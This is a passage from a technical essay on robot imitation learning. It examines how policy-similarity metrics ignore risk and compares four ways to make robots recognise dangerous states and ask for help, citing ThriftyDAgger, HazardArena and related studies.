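The robots trained with *CLASS* made a mistake that looks related. Lee and colleagues say the most common failure on the real robot was moving on to the next part of a task without finishing the current one. In the mug task, the robot sometimes failed to grasp the mug but still moved to the rack with its gripper closed. With the diffusion policy, it grasped the mug in 16 of 20 trials and hung it up in 13, so four of the seven failures were missed grasps. Lee and colleagues don't say in how many of those four the robot still moved to the rack.

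Training on similar action sequences could produce this behaviour. In the demonstrations, experts closed the gripper on the mug and then moved to the rack. The gripper always held a mug during that move, so the encoder could match images by their next 16 actions without representing the mug in the gripper, much as the CoinRun agent's features left out the coin. An empty gripper would then be encoded like a full one, and the nearest training images would all be followed by a move to the rack.

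This mistake would not occur with an exact PSM, because the best response to an empty gripper is to open it and try again. The problem would be that the demonstrations don't include that response. Lee and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and at least three others are possible.

The policy may rely on the robot's own sensors instead of the image. The inputs in the mug task include the state of the gripper, and a closed gripper may be enough to trigger the move to the rack. *VREgo* (2026), which trains a robot on demonstrations recorded with a consumer VR headset, reports a direct test of this on a different policy. Reversing the input for the current grasp state reversed the first predicted grasp command in 146 of an episode's 155 predictions, while blanking the image changed nothing. The test covered only one episode in one unseen layout, but it shows that a policy's grasp commands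 may not depend on the image at all.

Another possible cause is that the robot carries out 12 or 16 actions before it looks again. In *LIBERO-RECOVER*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,178 situations in which robot models had made a recoverable mistake in simulation, and tested whether models could still finish the task from there. Success fell consistently as the number of actions per prediction rose from 4 to 32. This could explain why a robot sets off with an empty gripper, but if the trip to the rack takes more than 12 or 16 actions, the robot gets a new image on the way and still doesn't turn back.

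Ordinary imitation learning may be enough to cause poor recovery. The models that Liu and colleagues tested were trained differently from *CLASS*, and they also recover badly. OpenVLA-OFT completes 94.5% to 98.4% of the standard tasks in each of four collections, but succeeds in 39% to 57% of the easiest recovery situations, where the object hasn't been disturbed and the robot only has to repeat a failed action. Adding expert demonstrations of recovery to its training raised its overall recovery rate in the largest collection from 19.3% to 23.6%, so a lack of such demonstrations seems to be only part of the problem.

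*CLASS* training may therefore have contributed, but the evidence isn't enough to separate its effect from the other causes. The comparison policy on the real robot grasped only one mug in 20, and Lee and colleagues don't describe how it behaved after a miss. A more direct test would be to photograph the gripper closed on a mug and closed on nothing, from the same camera position, and check whether *CLASS* training moves the two images closer together than ordinary training does.

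### Safe and unsafe twins

A robot that misses a mug does little more than waste a trial. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures cases where the robot completes its movement but the result is dangerous. It pairs simulated household tasks that require the same movements but differ in risk. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a cooktop. In another, it inserts an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket.

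Chen and colleagues trained four robot models on only the safe task in each of ten pairs, which covered seven kinds of hazard, then tested them on both tasks. As training went on, the models got better at the safe tasks and also completed more of the dangerous ones. The same happened with a real robot arm. To avoid mistaking lack of skill for caution, they also recorded whether the robot approached the object and whether it reached a point where the harm was nearly irreversible.

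This experiment is the closest measured case to the floor and the bridge, but it isn't an exact match. The right response to the dangerous task is to refuse, so the optimal actions differ and an exact PSM would separate the two tasks. A distance computed from the trained models' own policies would be small, because those policies carry out both tasks. The experiment therefore shows how comparing actions can fail when the training data contain no refusals, not that the exact metric fails.

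MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, has a cleaner pair of tasks. In LavaCrossing, the agent must get through gaps in strips of lava, and SimpleCrossing replaces the lava with walls. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) uses both kinds of task as a source of prior knowledge for a new agent, which earns a reward only at the goal.

If a wall world and a lava world have the same layout, they have the same shortest paths, so with consistent tie-breaking the PSM distance between matching states is 0. But with γ = 0.99, walking into a wall wastes one step and reduces the return the agent can still earn by 1%, while walking into lava reduces it to 0. A limited search found no study that measured how far apart a PSE places such pairs of states.

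## How can risk be brought back into the judgement?

The PSM puts the floor and the narrow bridge at distance 0 because the robot should walk straight ahead on both, even though a fall from the bridge carries a penalty of 100. A designer can account for that penalty in at least four places: the distance itself, a separate test, the threshold for asking, or the set of actions that the distance compares.

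### Adding a cost to the distance

The most direct change is an extra term in the recursion:

$$d_\lambda(x,y) = \mathrm{DIST}\big(\pi(x), \pi(y)\big) + \lambda\,|c(x) - c(y)| + \gamma\, W_1(d_\lambda)\big(P^{\pi}(\cdot \mid x),\, P^{\pi}(\cdot \mid y)\big)$$

Here π is the policy the robot actually carries out, including its mistakes, and *c*(*x*) is its expected cost at the next step. With λ = 0.1, ten units of expected cost count as much as one completely different action. The contraction argument still holds if costs have an upper limit, because the new term doesn't depend on the candidate distance and so cancels, as DIST does.

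With a 1% chance of a wrong step, the expected cost is 1 per step on the bridge and almost 0 on the floor. Suppose the bridge goes on forever, and a fallen robot has no further costs and is at distance 0 from a robot on the floor. With γ = 0.9, the distance *D* between bridge and floor satisfies *D* = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.99*D*, so it rises from 0 to about 0.92. At the start of a ten-step bridge, it is about 0.63. If *c* described a robot that never slips, the expected cost would be 0 on the bridge too, and the new term would add nothing.

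The cost term also restores a guarantee on how much outcomes can differ. Tao, Xu and You (2025) prove in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* that a reward-based distance between states in two environments limits the difference in their returns, even under a policy that isn't optimal. By the same argument, with costs in place of rewards, the expected total costs from *x* and *y* differ by at most *d*_λ(*x*, *y*)/λ. For the endless bridge, that limit is 9.2, which is exactly a robot's expected discounted cost there.

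But the term also brings back some of the strictness of reward-based distances. Suppose the robot has learned to cross the endless bridge and comes to a higher one, where a fall costs 1,000. It should still walk straight ahead, but the distance between the two bridges is about 8.3. A stored state from another high bridge, at a corner where the robot has to turn left, is only about 1 away. A robot that copied its nearest neighbour would turn left and fall. With λ = 0.01, the nearest neighbour is the right match again, but the floor and the lower bridge are only 0.09 apart. A safer design would choose the action to copy with the plain PSM and use the cost difference only to decide whether to trust that choice.

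The cost term would also change what an embedding learns. At β = 0.01, the contrastive loss treats a distance of 0.92 as no match, so training would push the bridge's embedding away from the floor's. This would encourage the network to represent the drop beside the bridge, but the network would no longer learn to apply what it learned from walking on the floor to the bridge.

A limited search found no study that adds costs to the PSM, but there is related work on bisimulation. Lesy, Troch and colleagues developed Safety-Aware Invariant Representations, a method that learns a bisimulation-based representation from images and takes safety into account. It is designed for constrained environments, which record costs separately from rewards and limit the total cost. They report that it outperforms existing safe-learning methods when the distractions in the image keep changing. *Q-Supervised Contrastive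 Representation* (Yang et al., 2025) instead uses action values to guide contrastive learning from recorded data. Its agents had almost no safety violations in more than half of the benchmark tasks, compared with a quarter for the best earlier method. Both results suggest that a representation can take danger into account, though neither study tests whether it would help an agent recognise when to ask for help.

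Costs are also hard to learn. Cen, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Feasibility Consistent Representation Learning for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that safety constraints are typically harder to estimate than rewards because the signals are sparse. A robot that takes 100 steps on bridges has a 37% chance of never falling, in which case it would estimate the cost as 0. Guaranteeing the accuracy of learned distances takes far more data. For two environments of 20 states each, with γ = 0.9 and rewards that differ by at most 1, the formula of Tao and colleagues requires about 24 million samples per state and action to keep the error below 0.5 with 95% confidence. This is a worst-case figure, and a real learner may need far fewer samples.

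### A separate test for risk

Another option is to keep the distance unchanged and estimate the danger separately. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) designed a robot that asks for help when a state is either novel or risky. They argue that novelty alone isn't enough because it doesn't show how precisely the robot must act. Bringing a fork close to someone's mouth takes care however often the robot has done it. Differences in action aren't enough either, because a large difference may be harmless when the gripper is moving through empty space but harmful when it is grasping an object.

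One algorithm measures novelty by training several policies on different random samples of a supervisor's demonstrations and checking how much their proposed actions vary. It measures risk by training a network to estimate the discounted probability that the robot will complete the task, then subtracting this from 1. The supervisor chooses the share of steps that may trigger a request for help, and the algorithm sets the novelty and risk thresholds so that this share of the states visited so far exceeds each one. The robot takes back control when its proposed action is close to the supervisor's and the risk is below the median.

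In the main test, a simulated robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg, and the target was for 1% of steps to trigger a request. HG-DAgger, one of the comparison methods, relies on a person who watches throughout and decides when to step in.

| Method | Supervisor's actions per training episode | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 43.6 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
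| without the novelty test | 35.1 | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| without the risk test | 7.8 | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 20.3 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

Removing either test made the trained robot much less successful on its own. For the risk test, this may be partly because the robot had far fewer of the supervisor's actions to learn from. The last column is more relevant to the question of when to ask. It shows eight failures without the novelty test and two without the risk test, and those two could be due to chance. The results are therefore better evidence for the novelty test than for the risk test.

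Hoque and colleagues also had ten people look after three simulated robots while playing a memory game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots interrupted the players less often and completed an average of 9.2 tasks, compared with 5.1 for the next-best methods.

An accurate risk estimate would be higher on the bridge than on the floor, but it would also rise with distance from the goal. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps to go, the discounted probability of success is 0.99¹⁰ on the floor, from discounting alone. On the bridge it is 0.99²⁰, because the robot also has a 1% chance of falling at each step. The risk is one minus this probability, or about 0.10 on the floor and 0.18 on the bridge. But it is also 0.18 on a floor with twenty steps to go, so the estimate can't distinguish a short dangerous walk from a long safe one. It is also the same whether a fall costs 100 or 1,000. Estimating the expected cost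 instead would fix both problems, provided the robot has costs to learn from.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that ThriftyDAgger's effectiveness depends on the accuracy of both its risk and novelty estimates. Hoque and colleagues say that the risk estimate should be trusted only near the states used to train it, and that the novelty test is meant to catch the others. This is a reason not to use a PSE as the novelty test. If the robot has trained only on floors and the PSE places the bridge among them, the bridge will count as familiar, and the decision will depend on a risk network that was never trained on falls. If the PSE vector is that network's only input, the network has to give the bridge the same risk as the floor. The risk network needs the raw observation as input, and it needs to be paired with a novelty test that responds to features relevant to danger.

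Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) try to improve on ThriftyDAgger's triggers in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*. They give an example from a driving simulator in which the car ahead suddenly turned right. The human supervisor thought an intervention was necessary, but the variation among the policies' actions gave no warning. They instead train a network to output −1 for the supervisor's actions and +1 for agent actions that differ noticeably from them. Training also passes these values back to earlier states, so that the agent can ask for help before it makes the mistake. They report a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in the burden of human takeovers and in learning efficiency.

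This trigger may still not separate the floor from the bridge, because a step to the side differs from the supervisor's action by the same amount on both. Danger affects training mainly through when the supervisor chooses to step in. If the supervisor intervenes more often on bridges, the network can learn to trigger requests there.

*Reward-DAgger*, the progress-based trigger by Li and colleagues, did better than ThriftyDAgger on three of four tasks with a real robot arm. After two rounds of corrections, its success rates over 20 trials per task were 80%, 40%, 45% and 90%, compared with 55%, 25%, 50% and 80% for ThriftyDAgger, which often asked for help during runs that were going well. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that Reward-DAgger asks for help only after signs of failure appear. This limits its use where failures are dangerous or hard to undo, as on the bridge, where the first sign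 of failure would be the fall itself.

### Demanding a closer match when the stakes are high

The robot could also keep the familiarity score *u*(*x*) but require a closer match in states where a wrong action could do more harm. A simple rule is to ask whenever *u*(*x*) multiplied by the stakes, *S*(*x*), exceeds a constant. If the constant is 1, a robot on the bridge, where the stakes are 100, asks unless some stored state is within 0.01. On a floor with stakes of 0.01, it never asks, because the limit is 100 and two vectors of length 1 can't be more than 2 apart.

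This rule protects against bad matches but not against slips. If the bridge has a perfect match on the floor, *u*(*x*) is 0, so the product is also 0 however high the stakes are. The robot would then cross without asking and lose 9.6 on average.

Torrey and Taylor (2013) used the same measure of stakes in *Teaching on a Budget*, where a teacher can advise a learning agent only a limited number of times. In one of their methods, the teacher saves its advice for states with high stakes. In another, the student announces its action first, and the teacher corrects it only if the stakes are high and the action is wrong. This method combines stakes with disagreement, as the limit on lost reward does. In a driving task and in Pac-Man, the same amount of advice affected learning differently depending on when the teacher gave it.

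*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* compares the best action value with the average instead of the lowest. If one of 15 actions leads to a loss of 100 and the others are equally good, the best value is 100 above the worst but only 6.7 above the average. The average is less sensitive to a single terrible action that the agent would hardly ever take. This helps with the car on the empty road, but it could understate the danger on a bridge if the robot's usual mistake is the fatal one.

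Both measures need action values, and it matters whose they are. Torrey and Taylor use the values of a teacher that has finished learning, which they consider a better guide to importance than the student's partly learned ones. An agent deciding whether to ask has only partly learned values, like the student. If it has only encountered floors, it may have learned that a step to the side is harmless. It would then estimate the stakes on the bridge as close to 0, and the threshold would stay loose there when it should be tight.

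A person could check the agent's list of dangerous states beforehand, but gaps in such a list are easy to miss. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* tested this with 72 people and the video game Pong. Some saw a set of critical states that left out balls approaching from above, which suggested that the policy would probably miss such balls. They did not report significantly lower trust than people who saw a correct set. Showing people a wrong action in a critical state did reduce their trust.

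Agents can also try to measure how much they know before relying on their own values. *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2019) gave each agent in a team such a measure, based on a network that learns to predict the output of a fixed random network. The agents used it to decide when to start exchanging advice. The results were encouraging, but they come from a simple grid world. The robot on the bridge could use such a measure to tell when not to trust a low estimate of the stakes, as long as the measure's input showed that the bridge was new.

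### Making "ask" one of the actions

The PSM compares the actions of a flawless agent, which never needs help. We can change this by adding *ask* to the available actions and finding the best policy for a robot that makes mistakes. The argument below is based on the definition, and a limited search found no experiment that tests it.

Suppose the robot still has a 1% chance of a wrong step, but it can ask a mentor to take over the rest of the crossing without error, for a penalty of 2. Crossing alone loses 9.6 on average, so the best action at the start of the bridge is *ask*, while on the floor it is still *forward*. The current actions differ, so the distance between the two states is at least 1. If we also count each of the mentor's ten steps as a difference from walking alone, the distance is about 6.5 with γ = 0.9.

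The best action depends on how much of the bridge remains. With three steps left, the expected loss is 2.97, so the robot should still ask. With two left, it is 1.99, just below the penalty for asking, so the robot should finish crossing on its own.

The mathematics needs no new proof, because mistakes become part of the environment's transition probabilities. The altered environment still has an optimal policy, so the contraction argument and the theorem about copied actions both apply. Transfer between bridges also still works. The best action at the start of both the ordinary bridge and the one with a penalty of 1,000 is *ask*, so a robot that has learned to ask on one can copy that decision on the other. A close match under this metric no longer means that the robot should go ahead alone, since the action to copy may be a request for help.

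A *stop* action works similarly but depends on how much the goal is worth. With no mentor, the robot does better to stay where it is if reaching the far side earns 5, but it should cross despite the risk if reaching it earns 20.

All this assumes that the mentor is reliable and that whoever computes the policy knows the robot's error rate and the penalties for falling and for asking for help, in the same units. Small errors in these numbers can matter a lot, because the distance changes abruptly. Asking is just worthwhile at an error rate of 0.21% per step, which makes the distance at least 1, but if the rate drops to 0.19%, asking is no longer worthwhile and the distance falls to 0. If a cost term accounted for the same danger, the distance would change gradually.

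### Choosing between them

| Where risk enters | What the designer needs in advance | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| A cost in the distance | expected costs in the training states, including those of mistakes | simulators, where accidents are cheap and easy to record |
| A separate risk test | examples of success and failure in similar states | robots with a supervisor on call |
| A threshold that depends on stakes | reliable values for bad actions as well as good ones | tasks where a mentor or an accurate model can supply the values |
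| *Ask* or *stop* as an action | the agent's error rate, the losses and the price of help | well-understood tasks with known error rates |

For a robot that has to learn from experience, the separate risk test is probably the best starting point. The PSM can still be used to find actions to copy, and ThriftyDAgger has at least shown that combining novelty and risk works on real hardware. Its surgical robot, which routed a cable around four pegs, succeeded in 12 of 15 trials alone and in all 15 with help. Treating *ask* as an action is a cleaner solution when the danger and the burden of avoiding it can both be quantified, because the robot can then weigh one against the other.

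None of the four can reveal a danger that is missing from both the training data and the designer's model. A robot trained only on floors has no costs, failures or action values from which to learn that a drop is dangerous. If it asked whenever something looked new, it would ask at its first bridge, but it would also make the needless requests that judging familiarity by actions is meant to prevent.
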